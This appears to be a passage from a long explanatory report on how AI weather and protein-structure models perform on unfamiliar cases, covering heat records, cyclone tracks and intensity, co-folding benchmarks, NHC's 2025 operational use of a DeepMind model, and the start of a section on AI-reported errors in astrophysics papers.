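The AI models in the records study were already an "older generation" when it appeared, according to Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in it (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Carbon Brief). Zhang and colleagues expected newer models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with records, because these models are trained on the same ERA5 data. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues said they were still evaluating such models.

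For heat, the evidence so far goes against that expectation. Wessel and colleagues counted a heat record in 2022 as missed if it was hotter than every member of a model's ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble missed 39% to 45% of records, depending on the forecast length, while FGN, a Google model also called WeatherNext 2, missed 9% to 17%. That test treated the operational analysis as the truth, and FGN's developers had trained it partly on such analyses, so Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations. FGN's 64-member ensemble still missed fewer records, but the gap narrowed to about 50% for FGN against 62% for ECMWF's ensemble.

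*Beyond the record* tests four AI ensembles on 2022 weather, with ERA5 as the truth. On a score that also counts false alarms, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records from two to ten days ahead. Three also beat it on wind records, but a small version of GenCast did clearly worse. FGN and one other model lost their advantage on wind in long-range forecasts when the old record was broken by a large margin.

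About 99% of FGN's improvement in score over ECMWF's ensemble on heat records two days ahead came from days without a record, when FGN gave a record less probability than the ensemble did. On days when a record did occur, FGN's error was about 3% larger than the ensemble's, though comparing only those days raises the forecaster's dilemma again. Fewer false alarms help people who issue warnings, but that is a different benefit from better predicting the records that occur.

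### Locating tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* covers every tropical cyclone in its test years whose sustained winds reached at least 64 knots, the threshold for Category 1. The paper tests versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5 on the 125 storms of 2021–2023. For the 53 storms of 2025, it tests FGN and an operational GenCast, both trained further on operational analyses. Each model produced 49 or 50 forecasts per storm, each 15 days long and starting about 12 hours before the first recorded wind measurement.

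A tracking program searched each forecast for a low-pressure centre with a warm core and matched it to the observed storm. At each forecast time, the researchers turned the predicted positions into a probability map and read off the density at the storm's actual position. An ensemble scores well if its forecasts cluster around the true position, and badly if they cluster elsewhere or scatter widely. Earlier evaluations often scored only the average position, which can't represent forecasts that split into separate groups, as ECMWF's did for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025.

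| Storms scored | AI model | Share of storms on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 106 storms, 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
| 106 storms, 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% |
| 41 storms, 2025 | GenCast, operational | 78% |
| 41 storms, 2025 | FGN | about 90% |

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the storm's true position. FGN's average score was 0.93 better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, so FGN typically assigned the true position about two and a half times the density that ECMWF's ensemble did.

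The position score leaves out forecasts in which the storm never appeared, and storms that appeared in too few forecasts. This leaves only 41 of the 53 storms from 2025, and probably excludes some of the hardest to predict. FGN also did better at detecting storms, with 79% of its forecasts containing the observed storm, compared with 66% of ECMWF's. But the study includes only storms that happened, so the detection rates could favor a model that predicts too many storms, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The position score is less affected, because predicting more or stronger storms doesn't make their positions more accurate.

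AI models don't outperform physics-based models in every comparison. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts one to five days ahead, reports skilful AI forecasts of storm tracks in 2023. But *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* acknowledges that GEFS, an American physics-based ensemble, beat the benchmark's AI ensembles on a probabilistic track score.

### Position and strength

The researchers measured storm strength by taking the highest wind near the storm in each forecast, averaging it over the ensemble and comparing it with the highest wind in the reference data. FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds in 2025, except towards the end of the forecasts, when many storms had faded. ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. FGN's position forecasts were far better, but its strength forecasts showed no comparable gain. Similarly, the AI models in *TCBench* needed later correction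 or special training to produce realistic intensities.

The models predict a cyclone's path better than its strength partly because of the size of the winds involved. The surrounding winds that carry a cyclone along extend over thousands of kilometres, so a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart represents them well. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the centre, which the same grid blurs. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms also predicted paths well but strength poorly.

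The training data adds to the problem because ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still forecast storms that were too weak, and a test against ERA5 would not reveal the error. In 2025, ERA5's peak winds were further below those in the operational analysis than either AI model's were. Although their developers had trained FGN and GenCast further on operational analyses, the models' range of storm strengths stayed closer to ERA5's than to that of the operational analyses. This suggests that the earlier training still influences the models, but the study didn't test that by retraining them.

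FGN and GenCast learned that, as in real storms, lower central pressure comes with stronger winds. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. The forecast storms have winds that are too weak and central pressures that are too high, but since deeper storms still have stronger winds, a statistical correction might recover some of the missing strength.

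The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. The newer AI models have the clearest advantage in forecasting storm tracks and heat, and the weakest in forecasting wind speed, where HRES kept its lead over the older AI models whichever data were used as the truth. A forecaster could reasonably rely on FGN to decide which coast to warn and still want a physics-based forecast of the storm's peak wind.

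### The amount of training data

Neither study shows that the amount of training data caused the AI models' successes or failures. All the models were trained mainly on about four decades of ERA5, so the studies don't compare models trained on very different amounts of data. FGN differs from GraphCast in its training goal, size, design, years covered and further training on operational analyses, and any of these could explain its better results. The improvement between 2021–2023 and 2025 also has several possible causes, because the storms and the AI models changed, and ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its ensemble in June 2023.

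The records study defines records against the years 1979–2017, but the version of GraphCast tested on 2020 had trained on data up to 2019. Some of the 2020 "records" may therefore lie within the range of its training data, and those cases would not test extrapolation.

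## Tests of protein-structure models on unfamiliar molecules

Drug designers mostly need protein-structure models to make predictions for molecules that nobody has studied yet. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Newer co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix, Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, also take a description of a small molecule, or ligand, and predict how the protein and the ligand fit together. Chemists call the ligand's placement in the protein its pose. All these models learn largely from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that scientists have determined by experiment.

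Researchers measure errors in these structures in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The usual test counts a pose as correct if its RMSD over the ligand's atoms is below 2 Å. With a larger error, parts of the ligand often sit beside the wrong amino acids, so a chemist using the pose to improve the drug might change the wrong atoms. Smaller errors can mislead too. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a pose that was off by only 1.54 Å but missed every key contact with the protein because the whole ligand had shifted slightly. In another, off by 1.70 Å, a ring of atoms faced the wrong way.

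Each prediction comes with confidence scores. The main one, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms will match the experimental structure. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence. Co-folding models also give an ipTM score, from 0 to 1, which estimates how well they have placed the protein and the ligand relative to each other.

### Confident errors in AlphaFold 2

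In X-ray crystallography, researchers map a protein's electrons from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with such maps for 102 structures. The researchers calculated the maps without using the published structures, so the maps couldn't favour those structures. The published structures matched the maps much better than the predictions did. The researchers also measured how far the predicted position of each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its published position and, for comparison, made the same measurement between pairs of crystals that contained the same protein but packed it differently.

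| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But even in the top band, where the median error is 0.6 Å, large errors are far more common than random scatter would produce. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of very large errors alongside the median. Some of the 10% of positions with errors above 2 Å probably reflect real flexibility, because 5% of positions also differ by more than 2 Å between two experiments.

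Much of the remaining difference was gradual distortion, in which each region had the right shape but distant regions had shifted relative to one another. Smoothly bending each prediction towards the published structure reduced the median difference from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, the same as for pairs of crystals after the same treatment. Side chains, the parts of amino acids that usually touch a drug, were less reliable. About 7% of those with moderate or high confidence clearly conflicted with the maps, compared with 2% for pairs of crystals. The amino acids that the original publications discussed by name were wrong just as often.

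AlphaFold 2 ignored ligands, which can change a protein's shape. Terwilliger and colleagues gave this as one reason not to expect every detail of its predictions to be right. Co-folding models take ligands into account, but in the tests below they still miss some of the shape changes that ligands cause.

### Sorting test cases by likeness to the training data

Researchers commonly test co-folding models on structures published after the training data ends. This is a weak test, because new structures often show proteins that have already been studied, with similar ligands in the same pocket. AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å on the widely used PoseBusters test, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that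 87% of the complexes in that test closely resembled something in the training data.

Škrinjar and colleagues built a stricter test, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each complex, they searched the training data for the closest match. They scored its similarity from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the pocket that matched by a measure of how much the two ligand poses overlapped in shape and chemistry. If 90% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 30%, the score is 27. A prediction counted as correct if its RMSD was below 2 Å and it reproduced the distances between ligand and protein well.

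All four models did worse as likeness fell, and they succeeded on only about 20% of the least familiar cases. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters calls the decline almost linear and points out that the 80% to 90% success rates in most co-folding studies hold only for cases with a likeness above about 80. Drug designers disagree about how much this matters. Those who work on well-studied protein families are mostly in the range where the models do well, while those who work on new targets are mostly outside it.

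Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar cases were harder. They used a conventional docking program, which tries many positions of a ligand in a fixed protein shape and scores each by its physical fit. Given the experimental shape of the pocket, the program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the unfamiliar cases were not physically harder. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket, even for unfamiliar cases, and their errors were in the ligand's pose within it.

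In another comparison, a simple program laid each new ligand over the ligand in the closest training example and adjusted it slightly. The program came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate on familiar cases when the researchers scored only the RMSD. The researchers chose the closest example by looking at the true answer, which gave the program an unfair advantage. Still, its success means a high score on familiar cases is little evidence that a model has learned how molecules bind.

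The models did better on ligands that appear often in the training data, such as cofactors, the helper molecules that many proteins use. Most of their successes on unfamiliar complexes involved such ligands. When the researchers removed every ligand with at least 100 closely similar ligands in the training data, success rose more evenly with similarity to the training data.

Boltz-2 offers a test of whether more data of the same kind would help. Its developers trained it on structures released up to June 2023, adding more than 25,000 PDB entries to Boltz-1's training data. This made many test cases more similar to the training data, but Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1 at a given level of similarity. The two models also differ in other ways, and few unfamiliar cases remained after the later cutoff, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain. Škrinjar and colleagues contrast this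 with AlphaFold 2, which could predict the structures of proteins unlike any in the PDB because it also drew on billions of protein sequences. Co-folding models have no comparable source of information about ligands.

### Outnumbered pockets and hard choices

Co-folding models can also fail on cases that were probably in their training data. Walters describes work by Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca on 16 proteins that can each bind one ligand in the main pocket and another in a secondary pocket. When Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1, it placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but was more than 10 Å off on most of the secondary-pocket ligands, often because it had put them in the main pocket. The PDB had released all of these structures before 2021, but most of its structures of these proteins show a ligand in the main pocket. Walters suggests that these common examples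 outweigh the few secondary-pocket ones. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, he reports similar results with Boltz-2.

The models also rank their own predictions poorly. Each of the four models in Runs N' Poses produced 25 poses per complex. The pose with the highest confidence was usually not much better than one picked at random, although the 25 often included a better one. *Pyrite* (2026) likewise reports that the confidence scores of Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2 barely beat chance at ranking poses, though its developers have a rival model. Better ranking would solve only part of the problem, because the best of the 25 poses also got worse as likeness to the training data fell.

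Instead of relying on a model's own score, one can check whether its poses agree with each other. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) analyses 13,396 sets of 25 poses from Runs N' Poses and reports that agreement is a sign of accuracy. This check takes little extra computation because the models already produce the poses. But it misses the error when a model puts the ligand in the same wrong pocket every time.

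### Pockets that can no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether the models respond to the forces between a protein and its ligand. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help to hold it. The researchers changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways:

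- They replaced each one with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold ATP.
- They replaced each one with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, oily rings.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, another co-folding model, mostly kept ATP in or near the pocket. After the glycine changes, all four still predicted the original way of binding. With the pocket full of phenylalanine, some moved ATP partway out and others left it inside, and several predictions had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. All four models had trained on this complex. On MEK1, a protein complex outside their training data, three of the four kept nearly the original pose after every change.

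The researchers then ran physics-based simulations to check whether the altered pockets could still hold ATP. The probability that ATP was bound was 0.61 in the original protein. With glycine it fell only to 0.42, because ATP could still touch the protein's backbone, so a model that left ATP in the pocket wasn't clearly wrong. With phenylalanine or dissimilar amino acids the probability was 0.00, so these versions are the strongest evidence that the models' predictions did not reflect the physics.

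Masters and colleagues repeated the changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard collection. Of the poses it had originally predicted correctly, more than half stayed the same after each kind of change. The problem persisted in high-confidence predictions. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, 78% had a correct pose before the changes, and between 42% and 52% kept it afterwards. The collection dates from 2016, so AlphaFold 3 had probably trained on most of these complexes.

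The inputs may explain much of this. Co-folding models look up related proteins in databases and use them as evidence of a protein's shape. If a few amino acids are changed, the search will probably return the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same even though the pocket can no longer bind the ligand.

In a further test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose to block the contacts that hold the sugar in its pocket. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, and the other models responded later. The researchers treat Chai-1's quick response as the expected one, but in their own simulations the probability that glucose stayed bound was still 0.81 with one methyl group and fell to 0.06 only with the second. These simulations suggest that Chai-1 responded too early and the other models too late.

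A co-folding model always outputs a pose, so in these tests it can indicate that a ligand doesn't bind only by placing it elsewhere on the protein or by giving a low confidence score. Also, nobody designing a drug would change 11 amino acids at once. But the result is good evidence that a plausible pose with high confidence doesn't establish that the ligand binds.

### New ligands for one viral protein

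The best evidence in the models' favour comes from a drug project on Mac1, part of a protein in SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers hope to block Mac1 with antiviral drugs. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) had determined crystal structures of 551 ligands in Mac1 but had not published them, so no model could have trained on them. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, they scored predictions for the 489 ligands whose structures were clear enough.

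One study compared three co-folding models with DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program. The co-folding models received only the sequence of the protein, Mac1, and a description of the ligand, while DOCK3.7 received an experimental structure of Mac1 bound to an early inhibitor.

| Method | Ligand in the right area of the pocket | Pose within 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 92% | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | 90% | about 70% |
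| Boltz-2 | 91% | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 80% | 40% |

All three co-folding models did better than docking, even though docking started with more information about the pocket. Boltz-2 did worse than the other two, although its later training cutoff could have given it more Mac1 structures to learn from.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether AlphaFold 3's error depended on how similar a ligand was to those in the training data. For each new ligand, they found the most similar training ligand by two measures, one comparing small chemical fragments and the other comparing the largest structure the two molecules share. The error had no meaningful relation to either measure. AlphaFold 3 placed some ligands to within 1 Å even though they resembled nothing in the training data.

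This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, but the two studies define similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues also compared the pockets and how the ligands sat in them. Every Mac1 ligand binds in the same pocket, and up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the models' cutoffs. Most of the new ligands also belong to four chemical families, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the success rates. Their study is therefore strong evidence that the models can place new ligands in a well-studied pocket, much as the crystal networks could predict new combinations of familiar elements, but it can't show how the models would do on a new pocket.

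AlphaFold 3 did poorly on rare shapes of the protein. In 19 of the structures the ligand had twisted part of the protein's backbone, and in 20 it had opened a loop by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of the twisted shapes and none of the open ones, and it predicted a twist in 8 cases where there was none. It often placed the ligand correctly anyway, so the usual score for poses wouldn't reveal the error. A chemist designing a drug around the open shape would get a pocket with the wrong shape.

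Confidence scores were more useful in Kim and colleagues' study than in Runs N' Poses. AlphaFold 3 scored a correct pose higher than an incorrect one about 76% of the time, and the ipTM scores of Chai-1 and Boltz-2 did about as well. However, Kim and colleagues compared different ligands, which is easier than choosing among 25 poses of the same ligand. Even so, all the methods misplaced one large, flexible compound, for which AlphaFold 3 gave a confidence of 86.

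### Telling binders from non-binders

Every Mac1 ligand in that study was already known to bind. Early in a drug project, chemists also need to find the few binders among many candidates. Kim and colleagues tested how well methods do this, using molecules from three earlier searches in which researchers docked between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules by computer and then tested hundreds of them in the laboratory. The table gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, so 50% is no better than guessing.

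| Target | Binders among those tested | DOCK3.7 | Boltz-2 predicted potency | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 201 of 506 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 247 of 1,293 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 of 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score was little use for predicting whether a molecule binds, which fits the altered-pocket results. Its developers designed the score to estimate whether a pose is accurate. Boltz-2's separate potency predictor roughly matched docking, which is about 10,000 times faster. Kim and colleagues caution that the comparison may favour docking because docking had selected the molecules, although the earlier researchers had deliberately included some with poor docking scores.

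Boltz-2 ranked known binders better than docking did. For 202 Mac1 ligands, its predicted potency had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured potency, compared with a magnitude of about 0.2 for docking. But it overestimated the potency of most of them, and its average error was about 1.6 kilocalories per mole, compared with 0.93 for guessing the average potency for every ligand. Correcting the predictions with a straight-line fit to the measurements reduced the error to about 0.7. So a project that had already measured some ligands could use Boltz-2 to rank new ones.

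### Whether data or design brought the newer gains

Several companies report much better results on unfamiliar cases. Genesis Molecular AI (Dobles et al.) built Pearl, which trains on both simulated and experimental structures. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a private successor to AlphaFold 3. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* describes a project in which five drug companies continued training OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on their private structures.

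All the figures below come from the developers. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, gives the IsoDDE figures from the company's technical report.

| System | Test | Comparison model | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 111 private structures, best of five poses | Boltz-1x, 36.6% | 62.0% |
| IsoDDE | Least familiar group in Runs N' Poses | AlphaFold 3, 23.3% | 50% |
| OpenFold3 with private data | 1,056 private structures held out of training | OpenFold3 before the extra training, 28.9% | 46.8% |

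The OpenFold3 project provides the clearest evidence about the effect of more training data, because the companies took an existing model and trained it further on 20,167 new structures. Each company kept its structures on its own computers and shared only the changes that training made to the model. Apheris, which runs the network, reports that the joint model also beat the versions trained on a single company's data in its comparison.

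It is less clear whether the gain extends to truly unfamiliar cases. Walters describes the PDB as broad and company data as deep, since a company may determine hundreds of structures of a few proteins, often with closely related ligands. If the held-out structures came from the same drug projects as the training structures, the extra data may mainly have made the held-out structures familiar to the model, as the later PDB entries did for Boltz-2. That would still help the companies, whose next ligands will often come from the same projects, but it would help less with a protein that none of them had studied.

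Dobles and colleagues tested a smaller version of Pearl and found that its success on a fixed test set rose every time they increased the share of simulated structures in its training data, up to 582,065 structures. They derived these from public structures of 910 proteins, with an average of 640 ligands each, so the simulations added many new ligands but no new proteins. Pearl also has a new design with rotational symmetry built into part of the network, and its developers credit its performance to data, design and training together. They measured a scaling curve only for the data, so how much the design contributed is unknown.

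Pearl's 62% success rate also depends on choosing the best of five poses by comparing them with the known structure. With a stricter limit of 1 Å, its success rate on the private structures was 36.0%, against 9.3% for Boltz-1x. Dobles and colleagues acknowledge that the pose with the highest confidence is often no better than a random one, and that Pearl still loses accuracy on unfamiliar cases and reproduces memorised structures. Walters notes that its success rate on Runs N' Poses still drops sharply for unfamiliar pockets and ligands.

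IsoDDE has the most striking result on the least familiar cases, but it is also the result with the least explanation. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), which compares four other models on this group, could use only 90 ligands. With that sample size, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for a success rate of 50% and about 9 for a rate of 23.3%. The gap between IsoDDE and AlphaFold 3 is too large for chance to explain, but smaller differences between models on this group may be due to chance.

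Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that outside experts disagree about the cause. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, infers from the results on unfamiliar molecules that Isomorphic Labs "must’ve done something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that the company had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside can tell how much that data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is still making gains with public data. Max Jaderberg, the president of Isomorphic Labs, credits a combination of computing power, data and algorithms.

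OpenBind, a project led by Oxford University and the British X-ray facility Diamond Light Source, aims to add 500,000 crystal structures to the public data in five years. It is also running a blind challenge, in which entrants submit predictions before they can see the experimental results. The challenge closes on 16 December 2026.

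## Reports from scientific work that already uses these models

Hurricane forecasts are blind tests too, since forecasters publish them before anyone knows where the storm will go. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and scores them all after the season. In 2025 its forecasters used AI models in live operations for the first time, including one that Google DeepMind developed with the center.

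Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared that model with the official forecast and the main physics-based models. Track error is the distance between the storm center's forecast position and its position in the "best track", a reconstruction that the NHC makes after the storm. Intensity error is the corresponding difference in the storm's highest sustained wind. The comparison uses only the forecast times for which every model was available, so all of them are scored on the same cases.

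### DeepMind's model and the official forecast

The table gives average track errors for the Atlantic in nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres). GFS is the American global model, and HAFS-A is an American high-resolution model built for hurricanes.

| Hours ahead | DeepMind | Official forecast | ECMWF | GFS | HAFS-A | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 193 |
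| 24 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 45.1 | 170 |
| 36 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 155 |
| 48 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 71.9 | 135 |
| 60 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 87.2 | 117 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 107.1 | 103 |
| 96 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 145.3 | 78 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 180.2 | 59 |

For Atlantic tracks, DeepMind's model had a smaller error than the official forecast at seven of the eight forecast lengths. Its error was 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours, and the two were within 3% of each other at 96 and 120 hours. These figures support Michael Lowry, the hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, who writes in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that AI beat the official forecast at nearly every forecast length. Cangialosi and colleagues write in their summary that DeepMind's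 model was slightly better at short range, which understates its lead from 24 to 72 hours.

Lowry also writes that the model beat the official intensity forecast at most lengths, and here the figures don't support him. These are the Atlantic intensity errors in knots:

| Hours ahead | DeepMind | Official forecast | ECMWF | GFS | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
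| 24 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| 36 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| 48 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| 60 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 28.1 | 23.1 | 16.3 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 16.2 |
| 96 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 32.2 | 30.5 | 20.6 |
| 120 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 35.3 | 32.2 | 21.8 |

DeepMind's model was ahead at three forecast lengths, level at one and behind at four. The contrast between track and intensity was sharper in the eastern North Pacific. The model's track errors there were smaller than those of the official forecasts from 36 hours onward, by 27% at 96 hours and 22% at 120 hours, but its intensity errors were larger at all eight forecast lengths.

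It is still surprising that DeepMind's model matched the human forecasters on Atlantic intensity, because AI models in the retrospective storm tests forecast winds that were too weak. Lowry attributes the result to the training data, which included recorded hurricane intensities as well as ERA5. ECMWF's AI model was not trained on those records, and in 2025 it forecast tracks very well but had essentially no skill on intensity. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that a different kind of data mattered more than a larger amount of the same kind.

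### How much one season can show

The Atlantic track comparison includes 193 forecasts made 12 hours ahead, but they are far from independent, because forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm share most of their weather. DeepMind's model also wasn't available for the first two of the season's 13 named storms, so the effective sample is about 11 storms, and fewer at five days, since many storms don't last that long. With so few storms, one can change the season's average. Lowry reports that GFS turned Hurricane Melissa away from Jamaica too early, and that this storm alone raised GFS's Atlantic track errors by 20% to 30% at four to seven days.

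Seasons also differ in difficulty. The NHC allows for this by comparing each forecast with a simple baseline that knows only the storm's recent behaviour and past climate:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025 the official three-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic had an average error of 15.8 knots, up from an average of 10.9 over the previous five years. The storms were harder to forecast, largely because so many of them strengthened quickly. The baseline's error rose even more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, so the official forecasts' skill relative to the baseline rose from 43% to 50%, although average error alone would suggest that they had got much worse.

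### Rapid intensification

A storm undergoes rapid intensification when its highest winds increase by at least 30 knots (35 miles per hour) in 24 hours. This can turn a moderate storm into a major hurricane when there is little time left to evacuate. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about 10% of all forecasts.

The NHC scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which divides the number of correct forecasts of rapid intensification by the number of cases in which it was forecast, occurred or both. If 20 episodes occur and a forecaster correctly forecasts 8 of them and gives 4 false alarms, the index is 8/24, or 0.33. Correct forecasts of no rapid intensification don't count, so a forecaster can't score well by never predicting it.

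Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that the official forecast, which is made by human forecasters, detected more of the Atlantic episodes and had a higher index than any of the real-time models. DeepMind's model scored about the same as HWRF, an older physics-based hurricane model. The later report pools the 2023 to 2025 seasons, and the official forecast again ranks first.

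These comparisons use the mean of an ensemble of about 50 forecasts, which is a poor signal of sudden change. Suppose 15 of the 50 show a storm gaining 40 knots in a day and the other 35 show a gain of 10. The mean gain is 19 knots, well below the threshold for rapid intensification, even though the ensemble gives a 30% chance of it. Lowry reports that when forecasters at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) scored the probabilities instead, DeepMind's ensemble was the best guidance two to three days ahead in the two ocean basins combined, but did badly at shorter range. In September, Google changed the software that finds storms in the model's output, which may have affected these scores.

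Almost three days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall, the NHC forecast that it would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. The center had never before forecast Category 5 for a storm still at Category 1. Its intensity forecasts for Melissa beat every model at nearly every lead time, and its position forecast four days before landfall was off by about 11 nautical miles. Cangialosi and colleagues credit better regional hurricane models and the new AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to predict such rapid strengthening. The same year, though, the official forecasts badly underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

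### How forecasters use the model

Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model before issuing the official forecast, so the two are not independent. The model may have contributed to the official forecast's success with rapid intensification, and its lead on tracks might have been larger if forecasters had not followed it. One season without a control group isn't enough to separate these effects.

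The GFS run that starts from noon observations finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast is due. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, shifted so that the storm starts from its current position. The errors above are for these adjusted forecasts. AI models take only minutes to run, but in 2025 forecasts from some of them still didn't reliably arrive on time.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, the NHC's science operations officer, describes the AI models as additional guidance alongside the physics-based ones. He values them partly because they make different errors from the physics-based models. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is only 10 miles off, but if both put it 60 miles too far west, the average is still 60 miles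 off. He says one drawback is that forecasters still need to understand why an AI model gives a particular answer. He also claims that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That doesn't hold for the 2025 track errors, although over 2023–25 the official forecast was steadier from one issue to the next than the leading physics-based models.

For the 2026 season, Google offered up to 1,000 forecasts per storm instead of 50. An outcome with a 1% chance has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once among 50 forecasts, but should appear about ten times among 1,000. This helps only if the model can produce the outcome, so a larger ensemble could not have helped the FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms. The NHC published its full 2025 figures on 30 March 2026, so the 2026 figures will probably not appear until spring 2027. By then, the 2025 figures will describe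 an outdated version of the model.

### Disputed errors in astrophysics papers

Forecasters can check every weather forecast against the weather within days, but when an AI model reports a mistake in a scientific paper, somebody has to find out whether the report is right.

In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find "nearly 1000 major errors" in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the project indexed about 150,000 papers and screened 50,269 for warning signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, but this screening turned up very little. The 872 "major errors" came from a detailed check of only 659 papers (the 200 most cited and 459 added later), an average of 1.3 per paper.

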